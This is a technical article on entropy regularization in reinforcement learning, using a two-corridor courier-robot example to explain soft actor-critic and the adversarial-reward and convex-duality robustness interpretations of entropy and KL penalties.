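# Robustness and control-as-inference justifications for entropy regularization

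## Entropy bonuses and the question of what they are for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Entropy regularization adds a bonus for randomness to the total reward that the program tries to maximize. With this bonus, the best behaviour is to spread choices over several actions, favouring the better ones, rather than to take the action with the highest reward every time. Researchers also call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents its best-known algorithm, reports tests on simulated walking robots, and describes the aim as succeeding at a task "while acting as randomly as possible".

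The literature gives many reasons for adding an entropy bonus. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), a review that covers work from robot control to language models, lists exploration, smoother learning, a way to choose among rival explanations of expert behaviour, and several others. Taricco also warns that the same term can help in one setting and do harm in another. Many of these reasons concern how a program learns. It is harder to explain why a program that has finished learning, and has the correct value for every action, should ever take a worse one.

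### A decision problem with two actions

A courier robot stands at a junction in a warehouse. Its position is the *state*, written s. Its possible *actions*, written a, are to take the left corridor or the right one. A delivery by the left corridor earns a *reward* of 2, and a delivery by the right earns 1. Both corridors lead to the loading bay, where the task ends. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Here, either action takes the robot to the bay with probability 1, but that probability would be lower if a slippery floor sometimes sent the robot back to the junction. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process, provided that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

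A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go left" is a deterministic policy because it gives one action probability 1, while "toss a coin" is a randomized policy. If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected reward is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. This increases linearly with p and is highest at p = 1, so the policy that maximizes reward alone never goes right.

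The corridors are not essential to the example. Its two rewards come from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), which assigns them to the two arms of a slot machine.

### The bonus and the policy it favours

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A deterministic policy has entropy 0. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has entropy log 2, about 0.693, which is the maximum for two actions. The maximum for n actions is log n.

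The entropy-regularized objective adds this quantity, with a weight α, to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The weight α, called the *temperature*, sets how many units of reward one nat of entropy is worth. The best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. When Haarnoja and colleagues made the rewards too small in a four-legged walking task, soft actor-critic's policy became nearly uniform and hardly depended on the reward.

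The sum runs over every state the agent (the decision-maker) visits, so a policy can also gain by heading for states where it can randomize later. Some older methods randomize at the current step but ignore entropy at later steps, a difference that Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) call crucial in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*.

One more quantity makes the objective easy to solve. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average, under p, of the log ratio between them:

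D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The entropy bonus can also be written as a penalty of α times the divergence of the agent's policy from a *reference policy* π₀. If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the divergence is log n − H(π), so subtracting the penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. The two versions are equivalent only if every state offers the same number of actions. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that otherwise plain entropy draws an agent towards states with many actions, while divergence from a uniform reference does not.

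For a single step the best policy needs no calculus. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gets it by rearranging the objective until a KL divergence appears. Drop the state from the notation and define the *soft value*

V = α log Σₐ exp(r(a)/α)

and the *softmax policy*

π⋆(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α) = exp( (r(a) − V)/α )

Taking logarithms of the second line gives r(a) = V + α log π⋆(a). Put that in place of r(a) in the objective, and for any policy π at all

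Σₐ π(a) r(a) + α H(π) = V − α D(π‖π⋆)

V does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence, which requires setting π equal to π⋆. The softmax policy is therefore the unique optimum, and V is its score.

For the robot at α = 1, exp(2) = 7.389 and exp(1) = 2.718, which sum to 10.107. The softmax policy therefore goes left with probability 7.389/10.107 = 0.731 and right with probability 0.269. Its expected reward of 1.731 and entropy of 0.582 add up to 2.313, which is the logarithm of 10.107. "Always left" scores 2 + 0 = 2, and the coin toss scores 1.5 + 0.693 = 2.193. They fall short of 2.313 by 0.313 and 0.120, which are their KL divergences from the softmax policy.

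Longer problems are solved the same way, working backwards from the last step. Q(s, a), the reward plus the expected soft value of the next state, replaces the immediate reward. The soft value of a state is α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), which replaces the maximum of Q over actions that defines a state's value in an ordinary decision problem.

The temperature decides how soft it is. For the two corridors:

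| α | Probability of left | Expected reward | Entropy | Soft value | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 2.000 | 0.0005 | 2.000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.365 | 2.063 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.622 | 0.663 | 2.948 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 | 0.475 |

As α goes to zero, the soft value falls to the maximum reward of 2 and the policy becomes "always left". As α grows, the policy approaches a coin toss and the expected reward falls towards 1.5, while the soft value grows without limit because of the entropy bonus, which eventually makes up nearly all of it. The probability of going right stays above zero for every positive α. Even if the right corridor ended in a lift shaft with a reward of −10, the robot would still take it about six times in a million at α = 1.

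### What the bonus costs

A decision problem that the agent knows and fully observes always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the straight line 1 + p is a special case of this. At the last step, a policy's expected reward is an average of the available actions' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Some single action therefore does at least as well as any mixture, though a mixture can tie when two actions are equally good. This fixes the value of each state at the last step, so each action at the step before also has a definite value, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) cites the textbooks of Bertsekas and Shreve and of Puterman for the general case, which includes problems with no last step.

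The bonus therefore reduces the reward the optimal policy earns, unless all the actions it mixes are equally good. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that regularization introduces an error, and that the new optimal policy may not be optimal for the original reward. The robot's error at α = 1 is 2 − 1.731 = 0.269 per delivery. With n discrete actions, the loss is at most α log n per step, because the bonus cannot exceed that amount and the optimal policy never gives up more reward than it gains in bonus.

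Continuous actions, such as the thrust of a rotor, have no such ceiling. The entropy of a very precise policy can lie far below zero, so precision can incur a large penalty. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a small problem. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, actions within a narrow band (a tenth of the whole range) earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. At α = 1, the agent in the bad state can randomize over the full range without losing reward, for an entropy of 0.69. In the good state it has to stay inside the band, for an entropy of −1.61. The good state is ahead by 2 in reward but behind by 2.30 in entropy, so the bad state scores higher under the regularized objective.

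When Zhang and colleagues ran soft actor-critic on this problem, it settled on the bad side, while proximal policy optimization, their example of a standard algorithm without the entropy objective, found the good side. Ignoring a slight discount on delayed rewards, the regularized objective favors the good side again once the temperature α drops below about 0.87, so a badly chosen temperature could explain this failure. But they also prove that one can add states to any continuous problem so that the regularized optimum behaves like the worst available policy, while the true optimum keeps its value.

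The paper's simulations suggest that something similar happens in less contrived tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than the algorithm it was compared with at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. The two algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that entropy caused the failures. A modified soft actor-critic provides stronger evidence. It dropped the entropy term from its value estimates wherever they differed greatly from estimates made without entropy, and this mostly corrected the faulty behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

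The entropy bonus therefore needs a justification. Haarnoja and colleagues asked in their 2017 paper, "In which cases is a stochastic policy actually the optimal solution?" Two years later, Eysenbach and Levine observed more specifically that maximizing expected reward can be derived from the axioms of utility theory, while the entropy-regularized objective has no similar foundation.

### Means and ends

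The kind of defence an entropy bonus needs depends on how one values the randomness. Something has *instrumental value* if it is worth having for what it brings about, as a train ticket is, and *final value* if it is worth having as an end. Traditional moral philosophy equated final value with intrinsic value, the value a thing has because of its internal properties, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, separate the two. Philosophers still dispute the definition of final value, and Tucker examines three candidates in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, but "value as an end" is enough here.

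If variety has final value for the robot, at a rate of one unit of reward per nat, the robot makes no mistake in giving up 0.269 in reward for variety worth 0.582. If variety has only instrumental value, justifying the bonus requires identifying what variety brings about and showing that it is worth the 0.269 in lost reward.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues defend the final-value reading. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards matter only because they keep an agent moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says this inverts the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to serve reward. In one of their simulations, an agent with a limited energy store lives in four rooms, each with a source of food, and maximizes only the entropy of its future actions. It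 roams all four rooms, but when its energy runs low it heads for food with little or no randomness.

Its policy is a softmax, and its value function is the soft value above with the reward term deleted and a discount on the future added. Nearly the same mathematics therefore describes an agent whose goal is variety and an agent for which variety is supposedly a means to some other goal. Telling them apart requires knowing why the entropy term was included.

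Practitioners most often justify entropy bonuses as an aid to exploration. An agent that settles early on one action never learns what rewards the others give. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that adding the policy's entropy to the objective improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on inferior deterministic policies. Eysenbach and Levine question this justification because standard reinforcement learning can train randomized policies without a bonus. They also note that many papers in this line train a randomized policy but evaluate a deterministic version of it, which suggests that a randomized policy was not the goal.

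The soft actor-critic paper supports the second doubt. Haarnoja and colleagues compared their algorithm with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid, with five runs of each. The variant's results varied far more from run to run, so the randomness helped during training. For evaluation, however, they replaced the random action with the mean of the policy's distribution, and they say that making the final policy deterministic often gives the best performance.

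Another common reason for the bonus is that it makes a good policy easier to find. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, isolated this effect in a five-by-five grid with a better reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They computed the exact direction of improvement at each step, so sampling noise played no part. About a quarter of runs from random starting points still ended at the worse corner, but none did with an entropy bonus that shrank during training. The benefit depends on the task. When they varied the policy's randomness directly in simulated locomotion, more randomness led to much better final policies for two of the bodies they tried but made little difference to the final policy for a third.

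Theory supports this in simple cases. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) summarizes a result showing that, for softmax policies over finite tables of states and actions, the error remaining after t steps of gradient ascent shrinks in proportion to 1/t without the bonus and exponentially with it. But the faster convergence is to the optimum of the regularized problem. Eysenbach and Levine object that a smoother landscape does not explain why solving the wrong problem should yield a good solution to the right one. There is a fair reply when the bonus fades to zero, as in the grid, because the regularized problem becomes the original one by the end. There is no such reply when the temperature is fixed, and the robot keeps losing 0.269 per delivery.

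Exploration and easier optimization are instrumental reasons for an entropy bonus, and both concern learning. They give the robot no reason to turn right when it already knows the reward in each corridor. Two other arguments are meant to justify the randomized policy itself, as the correct answer to some problem. In the first, which Eysenbach and Levine develop, an imagined adversary may alter the rewards within a permitted set, and a policy's reward plus entropy equals the reward it can guarantee against the worst alteration. A later version lets the adversary alter the dynamics too. In the second, which Levine sets out, we assume that behaviour is optimal with a probability that grows exponentially with reward, then infer which actions are likely. The entropy term appears in the derivation. Neither argument assumes a preference for variety, but someone has to choose the adversary's permitted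 set in the first and the exponential in the second.

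## Randomness as protection against altered rewards

The courier robot believes that the left corridor gives a reward of 2 and the right corridor a reward of 1. Suppose these figures may be wrong, and the robot wants a policy that does well even if they are wrong in the most damaging way. We can model this as a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an imagined adversary replaces the reward r with an altered reward r′ from a permitted set, the *robust set*. The adversary knows the policy but not how each random choice will come out, and it picks the altered reward that gives the policy the lowest expected total. That total is the policy's *worst case*, and the robot looks for the policy whose worst case is highest.

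The best policy depends on which reward changes the adversary is allowed to make. An adversary with no limits could make every policy worthless, and if the adversary can't change the rewards at all, "always left" is still the best policy. Eysenbach and Levine found a set of allowed changes for which every policy's worst-case expected reward equals its expected reward before the changes, plus its entropy.

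### Entropy as a worst case

Their adversary writes down a distribution q(a|s) over the actions in each state, which fixes the altered reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a|s)

A probability is at most 1, so −log q(a|s) is never negative and adding it never lowers a reward. The adversary wants to add as little as possible. But the probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so a small increase for one action (q near 1) requires large increases for the others.

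The theorem, which dates from 2019, is that for every policy π

E_π[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ] = min over q of E_π[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log q(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

Take a single decision first, and drop the state from the notation. The alteration adds −Σₐ π(a) log q(a) to the policy's expected reward. This quantity is the *cross-entropy* of π and q, and it splits into two parts:

−Σₐ π(a) log q(a) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a) + Σₐ π(a) log( π(a)/q(a) ) = H(π) + D(π‖q)

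The policy's expected altered reward is therefore

Σₐ π(a) r′(a) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) + H(π) + D(π‖q)

The adversary controls only the last term, which is zero when q = π and positive otherwise, so the adversary does best by choosing q = π. The worst-case reward is therefore r − log π, and its expected value under the policy is the original expected reward plus the policy's entropy.

The same argument extends to longer problems because the policy and the dynamics alone determine how often the agent visits each state, even when the rewards change. The adversary can therefore minimize in each state separately, and the solution has the same form in each. For a temperature α other than 1, α log q replaces log q, which multiplies the entropy by α.

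The table shows the game for three of the robot's policies and the adversary's best reply to each. The entries are expected altered rewards.

| Robot's policy | q = always left (rewards 2 and ∞) | q = softmax (2.313 and 2.313) | q = coin toss (2.693 and 1.693) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 2.313 | 2.693 | 2 |
| Softmax (left 0.731) | ∞ | 2.313 | 2.424 | 2.313 |
| Coin toss | ∞ | 2.313 | 2.193 | 2.193 |

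Each row's lowest entry occurs where q matches the policy. These worst-case scores equal the three entropy-regularized scores from the previous section, and the softmax policy's is the highest.

Eysenbach and Levine trace the identity to a 2004 statistics paper by Grünwald and Dawid, *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*. In that paper's game, a forecaster announces probabilities q, nature draws an outcome x from a distribution p, and the forecaster loses −log q(x), which is large if the forecaster thought x unlikely. A forecaster who knows p does best by announcing p, and the expected loss is then the entropy H(p). Nature therefore does the most harm by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy.

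In the control problem, the agent corresponds to nature and the adversary to the forecaster. The adversary tries to predict the agent's action and must give the agent extra reward whenever the action surprises it. The reward for unpredictability therefore moves from the objective into the constraints on the adversary.

### An adversary who can lower rewards

The entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a penalty on divergence from a uniform reference policy π₀, and this penalty corresponds to an adversary that alters the rewards. Ortega and Lee described the adversary's best choice for single decisions in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues extended the analysis to sequences of decisions and worked out which altered rewards the adversary can choose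 from.

Write Δr(a) = r(a) − r′(a) for the amount by which the adversary lowers a reward. A negative Δr is a rise. At α = 1 the adversary may choose any Δr that satisfies, in every state,

Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)) ≤ 1

The average of exp(Δr) under the reference policy must be at most 1. The adversary can leave every reward unchanged, since exp(0) = 1, but it can cut one reward only if it raises another. When π₀ is uniform over two actions, the rise has to be larger than the cut because the exponential curves upwards.

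The proof reuses the earlier one. Define q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)). The constraint then means that q sums to at most 1, and Δr(a) = log( q(a)/π₀(a) ). The policy's expected loss is

Σₐ π(a) Δr(a) = D(π‖π₀) − Σₐ π(a) log( π(a)/q(a) )

If q sums to 1, the last sum is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. If q sums to less than 1, the last sum is larger still. The adversary's best choice is again q = π, which gives

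Δr(a) = log( π(a)/π₀(a) )

and a worst case of expected reward minus D(π‖π₀). At other temperatures the constraint contains exp(Δr/α), and the best choice is α log(π/π₀).

The adversary thus lowers the reward of every action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. With a coin toss as the reference, the robot's softmax policy takes the left corridor with probability 0.731 instead of 0.5. The adversary lowers that corridor's reward of 2 by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and raises the other's reward of 1 by 0.620, so the softmax policy's worst case is 1.620 in either corridor. The worst case is lower for "always left", at 2 − log 2 = 1.307, and for the coin toss, at 1.5, because the adversary leaves the coin toss's rewards unchanged.

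Brekelmans and colleagues drew the same pattern for a robot in a small grid, with a reward of 5 at a goal and −1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for stepping right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water.

### Why the altered rewards come out equal

Against the softmax policy, the adversary made both corridors worth 1.620 in the divergence version and 2.313 in the entropy version. The corridors are equally valuable in each version because the robot and the adversary are at equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the adversary made one corridor worth more than the other, the robot would gain by taking it more often. A player at equilibrium can therefore mix two actions only if both are worth the same. Game theorists call this the *indifference condition*, and Brekelmans and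 colleagues credit Ortega and Lee with pointing it out for single decisions.

The softmax formula gives the same answer directly, since r(a) − log π⋆(a) equals V for every action when α = 1.

A policy that is not optimal fails the condition. Against the coin toss, the adversary in the divergence version leaves the rewards at 2 and 1, and the robot could do better by going left more often. Brekelmans and colleagues use the condition to check whether a trained policy has reached the optimum. In longer problems Q(s, a) takes the place of the immediate reward, and at the optimum the adversary's cut is

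Δr(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). The difference Q − V is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which the action beats the value of the state. Other researchers had already derived an equivalent equation under the name *path consistency* and used it as a training target.

If the adversary set both rewards to 1.620 and could not change them afterwards, the robot would be indifferent between policies, since "always left" would earn 1.620 too. The robot has a reason to keep to 0.731 only because the adversary would respond to a different policy by changing the rewards.

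### A guarantee that omits the original reward

In the entropy version, the softmax policy's worst case is 2.313. Under the original rewards, however, it earns only 1.731, and no policy can earn more than 2. The robust set therefore excludes the rewards that the robot trained on, because leaving both rewards unchanged would require q to equal 1 for both actions.

In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine called it an important caveat that every reward in the set is "easier" than the original. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), they wrote more bluntly that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". That sentence introduces a theorem about altered dynamics, but it is equally true of their result about rewards.

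Brekelmans and colleagues find this unsatisfying, arguing that a useful guarantee should cover at least some cases in which the reward gets worse. They also object that the soft value is larger than the value of any single action (2.313 against 2 for the robot), which is odd for a quantity meant to be a softened maximum. To address both objections, they analyse the divergence from π₀ instead of the entropy. The original reward then belongs to the set, and the guarantee of 1.620 is below the 1.731 that the robot receives when the reward is unaltered. The soft value now lies between the average reward under π₀ (1.5) and the maximum (2).

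Temperature also affects the two versions differently. Eysenbach and Levine report, with some surprise, in the appendices to both their papers that a higher temperature makes the robust set smaller. In their version, if one also admits rewards that are better still, the rises u(a) must satisfy Σₐ exp(−u(a)/α) ≤ 1. Raising α makes each term larger, so fewer alterations qualify. For instance, the altered rewards 2.5 and 1.5 are in the robot's set at α = 0.5 but not at α = 1. Eysenbach and Levine also ask which other rewards a set contains if it must contain a given one, but they contradict themselves, first favouring low temperatures and then high ones.

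With the divergence, more regularization gives more protection. In the robot's problem, the constraint lets any one reward fall by at most α log 2, because the term ½ exp(Δr/α) alone cannot exceed 1.

| α | Softmax probability of left | Upper limit on any one cut | Worst case of softmax | Worst case of "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.069 | 1.931 | 1.931 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.347 | 1.717 | 1.653 |
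| 1 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 1.620 | 1.307 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.386 | 1.562 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.931 | 1.512 | −4.931 |

As α rises, the guarantee of "always left" falls far more than that of the softmax policy. The coin toss matches the reference, so its guarantee is 1.5 at every temperature.

With a uniform reference over n actions, the two sets differ only by a constant shift in reward. The divergence constraint is Σₐ exp(Δr(a)/α) ≤ n, and the entropy constraint is the same sum with 1 on the right, so lowering every reward in the entropy set by α log n gives the divergence set. For the robot at α = 1, the shift is log 2 = 0.693, which is the difference between the guarantees of 2.313 and 1.620. The shift also explains the odd result about temperature. The divergence set grows with α, but the α log n shift raises the rewards in the entropy set faster than the set grows.

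Eysenbach and Levine (2019) note in an appendix that adding a constant to every reward in a robust set leaves the best policy unchanged. The entropy and divergence versions therefore recommend the same policy, with different guarantees, if every state has the same number of actions and every policy takes the same number of steps. If policies took different numbers of steps, the total shift would depend on the policy. Liu, Summa and colleagues make a related point in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using an example like the robot's in which two actions lead to the same next state. Only the gap between the two rewards affects how policies rank, so a set can contain many rewards that pose the same decision problem.

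The divergence version gives the more useful guarantee, but its robust set excludes some rewards close to the original and includes others far from it. If the left corridor's reward falls to 1.5 and the right corridor's stays at 1, the softmax policy earns 1.366, well below the guaranteed 1.620. The set excludes this case because the adversary has cut one reward without raising the other. It includes a left reward of 1.4 with a right reward of 100, because the large rise more than offsets the cut.

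A designer who wants protection against a specific list of rewards can use the list to choose the reward to optimize. Eysenbach and Levine's appendices show how to do this with a pessimistic reward r* that satisfies Σₐ exp( r*(a) − r′(a) ) ≤ 1 in every state, for every reward r′ on the list. A policy's entropy-regularized score on r* is then a lower bound on its expected reward under any r′ on the list. Suppose one corridor gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1, but the robot doesn't know which. The best r* assigns 0.687 to both corridors, so the regularized policy chooses between them with equal probability and has a guaranteed expected reward of 1.380. This policy does have the highest worst case, but its expected reward is 1.5 either way. The guarantee is lower than the true value because the method also protects against many rewards that are not on the list.

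### The constant in the 2021 theorem

The 2021 paper restates the reward theorem with a differently shaped set. At α = 1, the adversary may choose any r′ that satisfies

E_π[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp( r(sₜ, a) − r′(sₜ, a) ) ] ≤ ε

Eysenbach and Levine state that for some positive ε, the worst case over this set equals expected reward plus entropy. One can check this by substituting the worst-case reward r′ = r − log π. The exponentials become the probabilities π(a|sₜ), which sum to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the left side is zero.

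If ε is positive, the adversary has budget left over. In a T-step problem, it can lower every reward by a further ε/T, which raises the left side to ε and reduces the policy's total by ε. The worst case is then expected reward plus entropy minus ε, so the equality in the theorem requires ε = 0. Liu and colleagues prove the corrected formula with the −ε term for both the entropy and the divergence sets.

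The slip comes from the proof in the 2021 appendix. The proof uses the standard technique of replacing the constraint with a penalty in the objective, but omits the constant −ε that should come with the penalty. It also allows ε to be zero, whereas the theorem requires it to be positive. Setting ε = 0 repairs the theorem without losing anything. The 2019 version does not have this problem.

The constant ε affects how the result should be interpreted. Eysenbach and Levine describe the 2021 set as the rewards that are not too much smaller than the original, but with ε = 0 and a single decision, no reward can fall. The set includes the original reward only if ε is at least T log n, because each step contributes log Σₐ exp(0) = log n. At that minimum, the guarantee drops to expected reward plus entropy minus T log n. This is the guarantee of the divergence version, so in this respect choosing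 ε amounts to choosing between entropy and divergence.

### Which sets depend on the policy

The adversary's best choice always depends on the policy, but the set of permitted rewards may not. The 2019 set doesn't depend on the policy, since it consists of r − log q for every possible q. The 2021 set does, because its constraint averages over the states that the policy visits. For example, with two junctions in a row, the adversary could start from the worst-case reward, lower both rewards by 1 at the first junction, and raise both by 1 at the second. This stays within a budget of zero if the policy always passes both junctions, but exceeds it if the policy reaches the second only half the time. For their worked examples, Eysenbach and Levine use a smaller set that imposes the constraint in each state separately and so does not depend on the policy.

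The KL constraint that Brekelmans and colleagues use, written state by state, contains π₀ and not π, although the name of their set includes the policy. They contrast their set with one from *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (2021), by Derman, Geist and Mannor. In that set, each action has its own floor, r − α log(π/π₀), and the adversary may choose any reward at or above it, so the set changes with the policy. For the robot's softmax policy at α = 1, both floors are 1.620, so the set excludes the original reward of 1 for the right corridor. It also excludes altered rewards such as 1.4 and 2.8, which the divergence set allows. The worst case is the same in both sets.

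The equality is easier to obtain when the set of permitted rewards can change with the policy. For any penalty f(π), if the permitted set for each policy π contains only the reward r − f(π), the worst case is expected reward minus f(π) by construction. A fixed set does not allow this construction, so the equality holds only if the penalty has the right shape.

### Why every convex penalty has an adversary

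A graph of the robot's problem shows what the right shape is. The horizontal axis is the probability p of going left, and the vertical axis is the regularized score, 1 + p + H. The curve is a dome that starts at 1 when p = 0, peaks at 2.313 when p = 0.731, and falls to 2 when p = 1. Any reward function is a straight line on this graph, because expected reward is linear in p. The line's height is the reward for right at p = 0 and the reward for left at p = 1.

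The tangent to the dome at p = q meets the right edge at 2 − log q and the left edge at 1 − log(1 − q). These two values are the adversary's altered rewards, so the 2019 robust set is the set of tangents to the dome. Every tangent lies on or above the dome, and the lowest one at any p is the one that touches the dome there, which is the theorem in geometric form. At the peak the tangent is horizontal, so the two altered rewards are equal, which is the indifference condition.

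The argument uses only the fact that the curve is a dome. A penalty Ω(π) is *convex* if its graph never lies above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Subtracting a convex penalty from a linear expected reward always gives a dome (or, in the limiting case, a straight line), and every dome is the lower edge of its tangents. The algebra behind this picture is *convex duality*. Define the *conjugate* of the penalty as

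Ω*(Δr) = max over π of ( Σₐ π(a) Δr(a) − Ω(π) )

For a convex penalty, given a mild continuity condition, applying the same operation again recovers the original:

Ω(π) = max over Δr of ( Σₐ π(a) Δr(a) − Ω*(Δr) )

Substituting this into the regularized objective gives

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − Ω(π) = min over Δr of ( Σₐ π(a) ( r(a) − Δr(a) ) + Ω*(Δr) )

The right side is a game in which the adversary lowers rewards by Δr, which adds Ω*(Δr) to the policy's expected reward. A constraint can replace this added term. If the adversary reduces every cut by the same constant c, the expected reward rises by c and Ω*(Δr) falls by c, so the total does not change. The adversary can therefore always shift Δr until Ω*(Δr) is zero, and the robust set is every Δr with Ω*(Δr) ≤ 0. For the KL penalty, Ω*(Δr) is α log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/α), which gives the divergence set. For the entropy bonus, Ω*(Δr) has the form of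 the soft value, with Δr in place of the reward, which gives the entropy set.

Brekelmans and colleagues credit the general result to Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, whose *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust* (2021) proves it for any convex penalty, including penalties on how often an agent visits each state and action. Derman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, deriving the penalty from the set of alterations that a designer wants protection against. The penalty is the largest expected loss that the set allows. If the set is fixed, the penalty is always convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.

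Robustness to some set of altered rewards is therefore a very common property. If the quadratic penalty 2(p − ½)² replaces the robot's entropy bonus, the best policy goes left with probability 0.75, and its worst-case rewards are both 1.625. These values are close to the KL results of 0.731 and 1.620, although the penalty contains no logarithm. A penalty a quarter as large, ½(p − ½)², also has an adversary, but the worst-case rewards are then 1.875 for left and 1.375 for right, so the robot always goes left. Brekelmans and colleagues report that with penalties based on Tsallis entropy, a family of alternatives to Shannon's measure, the optimal policy can likewise be deterministic while the adversary still alters the rewards.

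One can also start from a natural-looking set of altered rewards. Liu and colleagues note that the simplest and most common sets limit the size of the change to the reward. Suppose the adversary can move the robot's pair of rewards by a straight-line distance of up to 2 on a graph with one reward on each axis. The best policy then goes left with probability 0.689, and the adversary lowers both rewards to 0.177 each. If the adversary can move them by at most 1, the best policy is to always go left.

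Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any collection of rewards, there is a reward function whose entropy-regularized solution is the policy with the best worst case over that collection. They construct it by using the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities as the reward. This does not give Shannon entropy a special role in robustness, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability is the softmax of its own log probabilities at α = 1, whether or not it is robust to anything. They acknowledge that finding this reward function requires solving the robust problem first.

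They also acknowledge that log q appears in their robust set because they began with Shannon entropy, and that other entropies would give other sets. To justify Shannon entropy in particular, one would have to argue that the errors to guard against follow its constraint, under which the adversary can lower one reward only by raising others, with an exponential trade-off between them. The theorems give no reason to expect such errors.

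## When uncertainty gives a reason to randomize

An adversary who can lower rewards does not always give the robot a reason to randomize. If the limit on the cut in each corridor is independent of the cut in the other, no mixture is better than both single actions. Suppose the adversary can cut each reward by up to 0.4. It makes both cuts in full, which leaves 1.6 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so "always left" remains the best policy. Other limits can change which corridor is best. If the left reward could fall by 1.5 and the right by 0.2, the worst-case rewards would be 0.5 and 0.8, so the robot should always go right.

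This is because the adversary can minimize each reward separately:

min over r′ of Σₐ π(a) r′(a) = Σₐ π(a) × (lowest permitted r′(a))

The right side is an ordinary expected reward in which each action's lowest permitted reward replaces its original reward, so some single action maximizes it.

### Changes that are linked across actions

When one corridor had a reward of 2 and the other 1, but the robot didn't know which, tossing a coin raised its guaranteed expected reward above the 1 that either corridor alone guarantees. If each reward can instead be 1 or 2 independently of the other, both may be 1, and then every policy earns 1. Tossing a coin helped in the first case only because a low reward in one corridor meant a high reward in the other.

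The robust set for the divergence penalty links the two rewards in this way, since the adversary can cut one only by raising the other. We can remove the link by letting the adversary cut each reward separately, up to the same limit of 0.693 at α = 1.

| Policy | Worst case with linked changes | Worst case with separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.307 | 1.307 |
| Softmax (left 0.731) | 1.620 | 1.038 |
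| Coin toss | 1.500 | 0.807 |

The largest possible cut to each reward is the same in both columns. "Always left" has the same guarantee in both because it never collects the reward in the other corridor. The two mixed policies lose their advantage when both rewards can be low at the same time.

The same distinction appears in *robust Markov decision processes*, where the adversary chooses probabilities of the next state, instead of rewards, from a permitted set. The set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the adversary can choose separately for every pair of state and action. It is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may constrain each other. Such sets are called rectangular because two numbers that vary independently between fixed limits fill a rectangle.

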